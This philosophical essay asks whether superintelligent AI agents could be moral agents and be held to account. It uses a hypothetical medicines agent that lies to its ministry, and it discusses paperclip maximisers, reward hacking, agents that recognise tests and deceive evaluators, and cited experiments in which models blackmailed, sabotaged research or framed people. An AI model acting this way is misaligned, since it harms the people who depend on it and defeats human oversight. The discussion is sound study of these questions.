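A reflectively consistent agent could rewrite its goals but would never want to. List's Luther could likewise have withdrawn his criticism, but nobody designed him to refuse. If the designers succeed, the agent keeps the goals they gave it, and Hakli and Mäkelä can argue that the designers also installed its loyalty to those goals. If they fail, the agent may end up with goals that nobody chose for it, and it would then have a better claim to be responsible for acting on them, whether or not they were good. Developers who want a safe agent therefore have a reason to prevent the changes that would do most to make its conduct its own.

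### An agent that cannot do wrong

After the deaths, the developers might try to build a replacement that could not do such a thing. Ryan Tonkens has argued that a machine which could not act immorally would not be free. Alejandro Rosas responds in *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines* (2012) by comparing such a machine to Kant's holy will, which agrees with the moral law of its own accord. Kant did not deny that such a will was free. Like Dietrich, Rosas thinks that engineers could leave out the selfish impulses that humans inherited from evolution. Ethical machines might therefore be closer to a holy will than any human is.

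Whether the replacement would be a moral agent depends on why it could not do wrong. It might often decide to abandon a region, but have a filter cancel the order each time. The patients would get their medicine, but the agent would deserve no credit. It would resemble Bert, whose programming steps in before he can have an unselfish thought, except that this filter stops bad decisions. Alternatively, the agent might see that it could withhold the medicines, understand what that would do to the patients, and reject the option for that reason every time. That agent would be acting for moral reasons, and it would also have alternatives in List's sense, since only its own values would rule them out.

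Nobody could blame such an agent for a wrong act, so it could be responsible only in the sense of deserving credit. We do not think less of an honest friend because it never occurs to her to lie to us. This suggests that the agent could deserve considerable credit too, although some people may feel that it would not, because it never had to resist temptation.

The holy will is a good answer to the claim that a moral agent must be capable of wrongdoing, but it doesn't answer the manipulation argument, because Kant's holy will had no designer. If developers chose the replacement's perfect values, Hakli and Mäkelä would deny it credit for the same reason they would have excused the original from blame. Rosas says that humans also choose among possibilities they did not set, and that having several possibilities is enough for freedom. But Beth also has several possibilities, so a defender of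 the replacement would do better to argue, as Matheson and Fischer do, that an agent's first values can be its own even if someone else chose them.

Rosas also foresees a practical problem, because a machine with a nearly holy will could judge humans as well as itself. It might conclude that our selfishness makes us deal badly with problems such as climate change, and that it would be wrong to leave them to us. Humans could try to block such conclusions, but Rosas thinks they would then have made a rational agent and denied it moral freedom. The block would work like the filter on the shipments, and the more often it had to intervene, the less anyone could learn about the agent's character from its obedience.

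## Would greater intelligence bring moral understanding and concern?

An agent that refuses to abandon a region for the patients' sake has to know that abandoning them would be wrong, and it has to care. Either is possible without the other, so a superintelligent agent may not have both. A doctor who sells a patient's medical records to a newspaper usually knows that it is wrong. A kind neighbour may care deeply about someone and still misjudge what would help.

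Moral agency depends on being able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, even if the agent often fails to. The doctor is a moral agent, which is why we can blame them for selling the records. A superintelligent agent might likewise be a moral agent even if we could predict that it would do terrible things, and it might behave perfectly without being one.

There is some reason to think that intelligence helps people see what is right. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, while much of the German population did. Most leading researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had other reasons to leave. And Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics,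 were enthusiastic Nazis.

### The paperclip maximiser

In 2012, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, such as money, only as a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper, is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility toward people, but it turns them and all the other matter it can reach into paperclips.

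The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then switch to a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The modest claim is enough to show that a superintelligent agent would not have to be good, but not that it would probably be bad, which depends on how the agent gets its goals.

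*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the modest claim as unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, intelligence always comes with values. That may be true of animals, but those values need not be moral. For example, a wolf uses its intelligence to meet its own needs, and greater intelligence would not make it kinder to sheep.

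### Could it think better of its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a superintelligent agent should be able to examine its goals and give them up, as people sometimes do. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds the means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which is like our own and includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think an agent would need general intelligence to escape human control, and they see no reason to think the thesis holds for that kind of intelligence.

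Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also assume it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between what the program can and can't realise is arbitrary.

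Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the idea without accepting it. Greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to accept some claims, for example that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "helps to win Go games" to the program, it will conclude that nothing is more important than winning, and it will be right by that standard.

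Häggström then asks what would happen if the paperclip maximiser wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Until it changed its goal, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, it should almost always keep its current goal. Dung makes the same point about a football player who wants their team to win. Losing that desire might lead the player to join the opposing team, so the desire gives them a reason to keep it.

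A paperclip maximiser would change its goal in exceptional cases. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it could find, but offer to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agreed to care about ecosystems. The maximiser would then change its goal, but only because doing so would result in more paperclips.

This leaves the question of why people can revise their goals if a superintelligent agent can't. Dung suggests that a final goal might be like our need for food and oxygen, which we don't reconsider. That comparison is doubtful, because hunger strikers act against their need for food when they think something else matters more. He also suggests, more convincingly, that the process that gives an AI system its final goals may be separate from its reasoning in a way that isn't true of humans.

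Häggström's argument works for an agent with one fixed and clearly defined final goal. He admits it is partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that an agent that changed its mind like that had never really had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible. Häggström also doubts whether humans have final goals in this sense. If a superintelligent agent had competing aims, as people do, it could use some to criticise others, and Müller and Cannon's expectation would be more reasonable.

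### Moral facts and motivation

There may be objective moral truths that a superintelligent agent could discover the way it discovers mathematical truths. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), an AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström points out that this argument relies on three disputed assumptions.

1. Objective moral truths exist, which is the view called moral realism.
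2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows what is right will be moved to do it. This is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement itself motivates.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Each part has serious defenders. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may hold both views.

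Many internalists say only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent agent might be neither. Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism offers no protection. He considers amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but do not care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and never feels any urge to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, and perhaps uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong".

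If a superintelligent agent announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it did not mean what it said. Internalism does not imply that the agent would spare anyone, a result Dung calls "not comforting."

Dung's reply shows that internalism can't guarantee good behaviour, but it also raises a problem for his side. If the internalists are right, the maximiser fails to make moral judgements that ordinary people make every day, so it does at least one thing worse than they do. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can answer that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, or that this is a failure of motivation, not intelligence.

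There are also possibilities between the two extremes. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a superintelligent agent's goals might change for a while and then settle. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the agent could settle on almost any goals, and if the Tall Order is true, it would always settle on what is objectively right. But there might be a limited number of stable goals, some much better for humans than others. Developers would then have to start the agent off near a good one.

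### Where its goals would come from

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) plays devil's advocate against Bostrom and argues that an agent might become ethical while working out what its goal is. Even the goal "make paperclips" is unclear. The agent has to know whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip if no paper or people remain to use it. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the agent has to learn its final goal.

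Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal, although learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the real final goal. His example is Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value warmth and company over money. We could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and merely found a better way to get it. But happiness is so vague that working out what it involves is hardly different from choosing a new goal. People do this by making their beliefs, aims and plans fit together, and Petersen thinks a superintelligent agent would do the same. His argument then has four more steps.

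1. To act coherently over time, the agent must cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that continue its projects.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the humans who gave the agent its goal, and from them to everyone who shaped their goals.
4. The agent will therefore try to reconcile everyone's goals with its own, and doing that impartially is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

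Petersen doesn't think this argument is conclusive. He puts the chance that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also excludes agents with goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a certain alloy, shape and size.

The third step is the weakest. An agent can know where its goal came from without sharing the aims of whoever supplied it. The agent might ask its designers what they meant by "paperclip", and so make paperclips that people could use. That would be an improvement, but the agent would be treating the designers' wishes as a guide to its task, not as something that matters in itself. It might treat everyone else's goals as facts to plan around, as a burglar does with a family's holiday plans.

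Dung looks instead at how developers train machines. With reinforcement learning, they can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles for ever, because this earned more points than playing properly. In these systems, skill and goals seem independent. Dung leaves open whether this would be true of a superintelligent agent, because only a narrower range of rewards might work for training an agent to handle complicated tasks in the real world.

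Language models also show that at least one version of the paperclip story is unlikely, the one in which the agent causes a disaster by taking a careless instruction literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals. Someone who asks a current model for more paperclips will get sensible advice about running a factory. But Dung's maximiser would also understand the instruction perfectly well and still not care what people meant.

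### Is the maximiser a bad moral agent?

Semler distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, which Semler says requires moral concepts and the ability to act intentionally. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame, so it must respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding too. Lennie, who kills without meaning to in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, partly knows that he has done something wrong but can't fully answer for it. Semler counts him as a deontic moral agent only.

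Some people would rather say that Lennie is partly responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but that an agent either is or isn't the kind of thing whose acts can be wrong. She adds that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, for example when someone is forced to steal a coworker's dog. If so, there could be agents whose wrong acts are never blameworthy. The example is imperfect, because a bad enough threat might make stealing the dog right.

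Psychopaths may be real examples of agents who know which acts are wrong but can't fully appreciate why that should stop them. On this account, which Semler finds plausible, they act wrongly when they hurt someone but are not fully responsible. The evidence for it is mixed. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting people, from mere conventions. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a different test, and psychopathic offenders did about as well as others overall. Semler notes that there are few studies, that few include clinical psychopaths, and that nobody knows whether the participants believe the moral judgements they report.

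Peter Railton draws a more hopeful lesson from psychopathy. As Dung explains, Railton takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of the world together. If the same were true of machines, it would be hard to build a superintelligent psychopath. But evidence about human brains may not apply to machines, and Dung would add that an agent could be very good at noticing moral features without wanting to act on them.

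The paperclip maximiser could belong to any of three categories, depending on what we assume about it. If it had no moral concepts, it would be amoral, like a lion. But a superintelligent agent would probably have moral concepts, because it would need to know what people consider wrong to predict and outwit them. If it had moral concepts but could respond only to facts that affected the number of paperclips, it would be like the psychopath on Semler's account. Killing people would be wrong, but the maximiser would not be to blame for it. To be a bad moral agent in the full sense, it would have to be able to spare people for their own sake and decide not to.

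Some readers will think it wrong to blame an agent that is completely indifferent to people less than one that hesitates before killing them. Semler can answer that exempting an agent from blame does not mean approving of it. We would have every reason to stop the maximiser, just as we would stop a lion, but no reason to expect better of it.

If strong internalism is true, the maximiser may not even be a deontic moral agent. Some internalists think that anyone who is never moved by moral judgements lacks genuine moral concepts. In that case, the maximiser's killings would be terrible but not wrong, like deaths in a flood. So people could agree about everything the maximiser knows and does but still disagree about whether it does wrong, because they disagree about what it takes to have a moral concept.

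In a similar example from Semler, a psychopath is put in charge of distributing welfare benefits and does it unfairly. The psychopath would act wrongly, but nobody would be responsible for that wrong, though whoever appointed them would be responsible for a different one. The medicines agent would be in the same position if its only final goal were to meet a delivery target. But its records might show that it had sometimes missed the target because meeting it would have caused deaths. In that case, it could apparently respond to such reasons, and its decision to let one region go short would look more like a minister's.

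### Good advice and moral competence

Current systems can give good moral advice. Semler mentions an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to moral questions above those by humans. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

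Such ratings measure what readers think of the advice, and readers might prefer it because it is clear and polite. Even if the advice is excellent, the model may not follow it, like the professor who doesn't follow their own advice. People who write to a newspaper about a dilemma have also already noticed the moral problem and explained it, so the model doesn't have to.

Kilov and colleagues (2025) tried to test that part too. *Discerning What Matters* compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. It tested whether each could pick out the morally relevant facts, judge how much each fact mattered, explain why, reach a coherent verdict and notice when information was missing. On standard examples, the models generally did better than ordinary people. When the researchers hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly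 worse than people. A shipping agent would need this ability, because its data would not be labelled to show that a delay in one column means deaths in another.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) recommends judging language models by their behaviour alone. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context, willingness to accept correction and moral imagination, and he illustrates them with a self-driving bus. The criteria could help a city decide whether to put the bus on the road, but they can't establish whether it is a moral agent. Brophy doesn't claim they can, and he assumes that such systems only simulate moral agency.

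### Semler's verdict, and what has changed

One of Semler's reasons for finding that existing systems have only minimal moral competence is how they were trained. Developers had people rank a model's answers, then trained it to produce answers that people would rank highly. Semler compares the result to a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing, but not for a moral reason. If people had ranked sexist answers highly, the model would have produced them.

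Semler also doubts that models understand morality, because understanding requires reasoning and they reasoned badly. They often gave up correct answers when a user raised a mistaken objection. They failed at multiplying long numbers and at other tasks with many steps, and they did poorly on questions about justice, duty and well-being. GPT-4 did well on a test of moral development, supposedly reasoning like a graduate student, but its training data probably included discussions of the theory behind the test. Children learn from rewards and scolding at first and later come to reflect on moral principles, but Semler thinks models trained on patterns and rankings can't make that transition.

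The points about reasoning are the most outdated. Semler examined GPT-4 and early reports on o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. A system that can prove the local smoothing conjecture can clearly reason through many steps. It might still reason badly about morality or give in to a persistent user, but we can no longer infer this from a general inability to reason. Progress in mathematics doesn't affect the comparison with the man and the joke, because he could be a brilliant mathematician and still care only about what the women think of him.

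### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) bears on that comparison. It examines how Anthropic could stop its models from doing wrong in fictional dilemmas, mostly through experiments on two older models. In the tests, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time on average.

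The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as many of these examples, it fell to about 1%.

They achieved the same improvement with less than a twentieth of the material by using very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Before training, an AI rewrote each piece of advice to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model trained on good advice also did best overall on a separate behavioural audit, whereas training on situations like the test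 barely improved the audit results.

So learning to explain to people why something is wrong made the model less likely to do wrong itself. This counts against the idea that models can learn only which answers earn approval in which situations, and it is what we would expect if the model had begun to grasp the reasons. However, the model might instead have learned to play a more admirable character. This second explanation has some support, because before the new training Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If concern for the victims had held it back, the name should have made no difference.

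Good behaviour in one kind of situation also may not carry over to others. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who stopped being honest whenever they changed jobs would not seem to care much about honesty.

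### Moral reasons or imitation

We may never be able to tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes good decisions, the reasons for them, apologies and doubts. A system that only imitated this writing could produce all of these. Asking it to explain itself doesn't solve the problem because, as Brophy notes, a model's explanation of a correct answer might not reflect how it reached the answer. People also invent reasons after the fact, but Semler thinks there is strong evidence that they can act on moral reasons at other times.

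In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung suggests that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them. This reflection happens inside the agent, so a convincing account of having reflected is not enough.

Better evidence would come from situations in which a moral agent and an imitator would probably behave differently. Such situations are unusual, because what is right usually agrees with what people approve of and what the training examples contain. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn faces one when he protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, despite having grown up believing that he ought to turn Jim in. Semler thinks Huck responds to moral reasons here, even though he doesn't understand them well enough to deserve full credit. Similarly, if a model came to object to neglecting one group of patients after learning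 from all its examples that the group didn't matter, imitation would be a poor explanation.

Researchers could also look inside the system for the pattern of activity that represents harm to patients. If they found it, they could weaken it and see whether the agent sent fewer medicines. They could also check whether the same pattern affected decisions when the agent had a different name, a different task or no apparent audience. If it did, concern for patients would at least be guiding the agent's decisions, whether or not the agent felt anything. This would be difficult at present. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that even current systems are hard to interpret, and that an agent with bad goals may have an incentive to deceive us about them.

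That incentive would make tests of a superintelligent agent especially unreliable, because the agent could probably recognise them. The most useful evidence about the medicines agent might be shipping records from before anyone thought of investigating it. They might show that it had made an extra effort to supply remote clinics whose shortages nobody would have noticed, even when this made its results look worse. This would be good evidence that it had once cared about patients, unless it had foreseen the investigation.

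## Could humans hold a superintelligent agent to account?

Suppose the inquiry concludes from the records that the medicines agent understood what it was doing and could have sent the shipments. If a minister had done the same, people would demand an explanation and could dismiss, sue or prosecute the minister. They may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligent agent that does not cooperate.

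Human moral agents have always lived among others of roughly equal power. Even a tyrant has to sleep, and depends on guards who might turn against him. So nobody had to decide whether moral agency requires that others be able to hold the agent to account, or whether this is only a fact about human life. If moral agency does require it, a superintelligent agent could stop being a moral agent, and so escape blame, just by becoming too powerful for anyone to hold to account.

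### Resentment and goodwill

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observes that if someone treads on your hand, you will resent it far more if they despised you than if they were trying to help you, even though it may hurt just as much. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the goodwill or ill will that others show us. They reflect a demand that others treat us with some degree of regard.

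In these terms, an excuse such as "He didn't know" suggests that the person met the demand even though he hurt you, while an exemption such as "He's only a child" is a reason to drop the demand. We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards people who are exempt, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. The Open University's teaching material on Strawson explains that we do not see someone to whom this attitude is appropriate as a morally responsible agent.

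Many philosophers have concluded that to be responsible is to be a fit target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment. An agent can be a fit target without being vulnerable to the people who blame it, even though this definition seems to make responsibility depend on other people. Some philosophers justify blame by its success in regulating behaviour, but Strawson argues that this is not an adequate basis for it. For example, you may resent a driver who splashes you and speeds away, even if you have no hope of improving his driving.

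Strawson's exemptions cover conditions such as childhood, severe mental illness and having had one's mind "systematically perverted", but none covers being too powerful. The last condition might apply to a superintelligent agent whose designers had manipulated its values, but the agent's power would be irrelevant. The relationships Strawson has in mind range from love to chance transactions between strangers, which weakens the objection that such an agent would be too strange for any human relationship. The medicines agent took orders from a ministry and reported back to it, which is enough of a relationship for the ministry to expect honesty.

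### Does a responsible agent have to be punishable?

Sparrow asks in *Killer robots* (2007) who would be responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chose its own targets. The programmers might have warned the army of the risk, and they could not have predicted everything the weapon would learn. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer for decisions the officer did not control. Sparrow thinks the machine could not be responsible either.

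1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of punishment or reward.
2. Nothing is an appropriate target of punishment unless we can conceive of punishing it.
3. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer.
4. The suffering must be real enough to us that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had done it a serious wrong.
5. No existing or planned weapon can suffer in this way, so none is responsible for what it does.

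An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, and this might satisfy people's desire for revenge. But no grieving relative would think a machine had been punished for its crime by being kept from playing chess online. Sparrow compares robotic weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but who are not fully responsible for their actions. He adds that this could be true even of a machine that made battlefield decisions far beyond any human's ability.

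Sparrow's argument requires only that we can imagine punishing the agent, not that anyone has the power to do it. A superintelligent agent that could suffer might therefore be responsible even if nobody could catch it. This matches how people judge human wrongdoers. A dictator who dies peacefully in a well-guarded palace still deserved blame, and his victims were right to blame him in secret, because hiring guards doesn't make someone innocent.

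The first and third steps are also doubtful. People blame a friend for breaking a promise without supposing that anyone should punish her. And retribution is the only purpose of punishment that clearly requires suffering. Punishment can also serve to prevent another crime or to declare publicly that someone did wrong.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley treats the lack of anyone to punish as an objection to deploying military robots. This could be a good objection even if Sparrow is wrong about responsibility. A government has reason not to leave life-and-death decisions to something it could never punish, just as it has reason not to appoint a general who is immune from prosecution.

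### When blame changes nothing

Boden, in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, considers what it would mean to accept a machine with human-level general intelligence into our moral community. We would respect its interests, judge its actions morally and argue with it about right and wrong. She presumes that our praise and blame could affect its decisions, and says, "If not, there's no community." The machine might learn to behave, as a dog does, or to be considerate, as an older child does. Even punishing it might be justifiable if that worked.

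The dog responds to blame because it wants to avoid a scolding, whereas the child can come to see why the complaint is fair. Scolding a superintelligent agent could be useless, since it might have nothing to fear from humans and no need for their approval. But a complaint can also give a reason. If the ministry tells the agent, "You lied to us, so we didn't look for medicine elsewhere," an agent that responds to moral reasons can respond to that one, however weak the ministry is.

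The medicines agent would probably have known this already, since it had forecast the deaths. But people are often to blame for acts they already know were wrong, and some of them ignore all criticism. If Boden's condition required blame to succeed, the most stubborn wrongdoers would be the least responsible. The condition is more plausible if it requires only that blame could succeed with an agent of that kind, but then it adds little to reasons-responsiveness. Boden also offers it as a condition for sharing a community, but an invader can wrong people without belonging to their community.

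Responding to praise and blame is not enough to make an agent responsible. Developers have trained language models on people's ratings, which influences what the models do but doesn't show that they are responsible for it. Blame can also teach the wrong lesson, since an agent that is blamed whenever it reports a shortage may learn to stop reporting shortages.

The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, is more willing to treat present models as responsible. They can consider reasons, and he expects them to act on their values more consistently if people tell them that they are moral agents. But he does not want to use their responsibility to justify rewards and punishments, which work only while humans control the models. He thinks it is more important to create models that want to be good. That should matter even more with a superintelligent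 agent, because its own sense of responsibility might be the only thing that could restrain it.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could have no rights against us, even to property, and would keep their belongings only as long as we let them. Our dealings with them would not count as society, "which supposes a degree of equality". *Hume on Resentment* takes him to mean that people owe justice only to members of a society of rough equals.

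Hume concludes this because he thinks the rules of justice, such as those about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. Two farmers who could burn down each other's barns both benefit from respecting each other's property. A farmer with nothing to fear from his neighbour gains much less from such rules, and in Hume's extreme case they would be useless.

Hume asks his readers to imagine themselves as the stronger party. If humans are the weaker party, his reasoning seems to imply that a superintelligent agent would owe them no duties of justice.

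1. The rules of justice bind only where they are useful.
2. They are useless between one party that can take whatever it wants and another that can never resist.
3. A superintelligent agent might become powerful enough to take whatever it wanted from humans.
4. It would then owe them gentle treatment, but not justice.

On this view, the medicines agent might have been cruel to let people die, but the patients had no right to the medicines and the ministry had no right to a truthful report.

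Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that the agent would no longer be a moral agent. The humans in Hume's example still have duties of humanity and do wrong if they are cruel. So, even for Hume, rough equality affects which duties a moral agent has, not whether it is one.

The argument also has consequences that are hard to accept. Hume says that Europeans' superiority over "Indians" tempted them to imagine that they were in this position, and they abandoned justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. But on his theory, they could only have been mistaken about how much more powerful they were. If they had been powerful enough, the same treatment would not have been unjust. Hume also remarks that men in many nations reduce women to something like slavery, but that women can usually charm their way to a share of men's rights. It would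 be better to say that the men had no right to do this, whether or not the women could charm them.

A follower of Hume could reply that a superintelligent agent would depend on humans at first. While it needed them to run power stations and make computer chips, keeping its promises to them would be useful to it. But on this view, humans would have a claim to justice only until the agent could manage without them. After that, they would have to rely on its compassion, which it might lack.

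### What a superintelligent agent would owe humans

For Kant, rational beings have duties to one another because they are rational, so a difference in power doesn't cancel those duties. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse (2018) explains how a Kantian might apply this to a superintelligence. On this argument, things are valuable only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so it would be inconsistent to treat them merely as tools. This would rule out deceiving them or hurting them for no reason. Risse says that if the argument works, a superintelligence might be a model of ethical behaviour, but he notes that many philosophers reject the argument. They may ask, for example, why valuing my own capacity to choose commits me to valuing yours.

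In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The patients could reasonably reject a principle that let a distributor secretly abandon them, because it could cost them their lives. Their objection would be just as good if they could not enforce it. The agent would therefore owe them conduct that it could justify to them, even if they could not force it to explain itself.

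Contractualists who follow Thomas Hobbes are closer to Hume, since they treat morality as a bargain that protects each party from the others. Risse suggests that several superintelligences might fear one another and accept a common authority, but it isn't clear that humans would benefit, because the superintelligences could agree to protect only themselves without consulting humans.

Risse also draws on Scanlon's idea that morality involves responding appropriately to what has value. A superintelligence might respect humans for the astonishing abilities of their brains. Risse admits that the astonishing abilities of animals have not usually led humans to respect them, but he hopes that a superintelligence would do better.

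A superintelligent agent might not agree that it owed us anything. An Oxford University Press (2015) blog post suggests that superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day decide that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. They could be wrong about this, as slave owners were when they devised elaborate theories about why other people's interests counted for less. Even if a superintelligent agent had a higher moral status than ours, it would need a further argument to justify ignoring us.

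*The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) asks what humans and superintelligent machines would owe each other. Risse thinks both sides would need protection. Humans control animals by creating environments where the animals are subordinate, but they may be unable to do this with AI. Machines strong enough to violate human rights would therefore have to be designed to respect them, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might eventually apply to some of these machines too.

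### Semler on moral agents unlike us

Risse has sentient machines in mind, while Semler considers artificial agents that meet all four of her conditions for responsible moral agency but feel nothing. She argues that, because of two asymmetries, we should care whether such an agent or a human makes a moral decision, even if we should not care which of two equally good doctors does.

The first is in moral status. Semler assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients. She notes that some philosophers reject this assumption, and that others, especially Kantians, might deny that an artificial agent could be a moral agent without also being a moral patient. If her assumption is right, the artificial agents could wrong us but we could not wrong them. Such an agent would have to sacrifice itself to save a human from even a minor rights violation, unless other people's interests were at stake.

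The second asymmetry is that the artificial agents could not share someone's sadness or feel guilty for causing it, though they could work out that the person was sad and treat that as a reason to help. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something that works like guilt, because it can accept that it was at fault, pay compensation and change its procedures. Semler agrees that this may sometimes be enough, but after an oil spill, people also want someone to feel bad about it.

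She concludes that these agents could be responsible, but that we could not hold them responsible in all the ways we do humans. Punishing them would be purely practical. We could reprogram them, destroy them, or punish them for things they had not done if that produced the best results.

Punishing someone for something they did not do hardly seems like holding them responsible. It resembles Strawson's objective attitude, which he thinks suitable for those we do not treat as responsible agents. Semler could answer that the agent still owes us explanations and can still deserve criticism. But if our treatment of the agent need not depend on what it did, much of the practical difference between a responsible agent and a faulty machine disappears.

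Semler would decide which roles these agents could have by asking whether a role requires a mutual relationship or someone who can feel how serious a mistake is.

- **Mechanic:** Semler would accept an artificial one. It might have to decide whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill, but she needs only a fair hearing and a working car.
- **Military commander:** This should be a human. Soldiers need to trust that their commander is in it with them, and a commander who recklessly sends a soldier to her death should at least feel bad about it.
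- **Juror:** This should also be a human. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and an artificial juror could never be in the defendant's position.
- **Doctor:** An artificial doctor would be suitable for a single appointment or a screening, but patients might reasonably want a human for long-term treatment. Semler allows that this could depend on the patient.

On these grounds, the medicines agent could plan routes and place orders, but a human should decide which region goes short. The agent will never need medicine, and the families would want whoever made that decision to have to live with the consequences.

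Semler assumes that humans assign the roles. She compares the inequality between humans and these agents to the one between adults and children, with humans in the adults' position. Adults may take away a child's phone, but not the other way round. With a superintelligent agent, humans might keep the moral advantages of the adults' position but lose the power, so they would have no way to enforce the agent's obligations to them.

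### The limits of law

Courts have long dealt with companies and governments, which can do far more than any one person. This experience might make courts better placed than individuals to hold a powerful agent to account. But Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that the law has a mixed record with companies and governments, and that superintelligent agents would add new difficulties.

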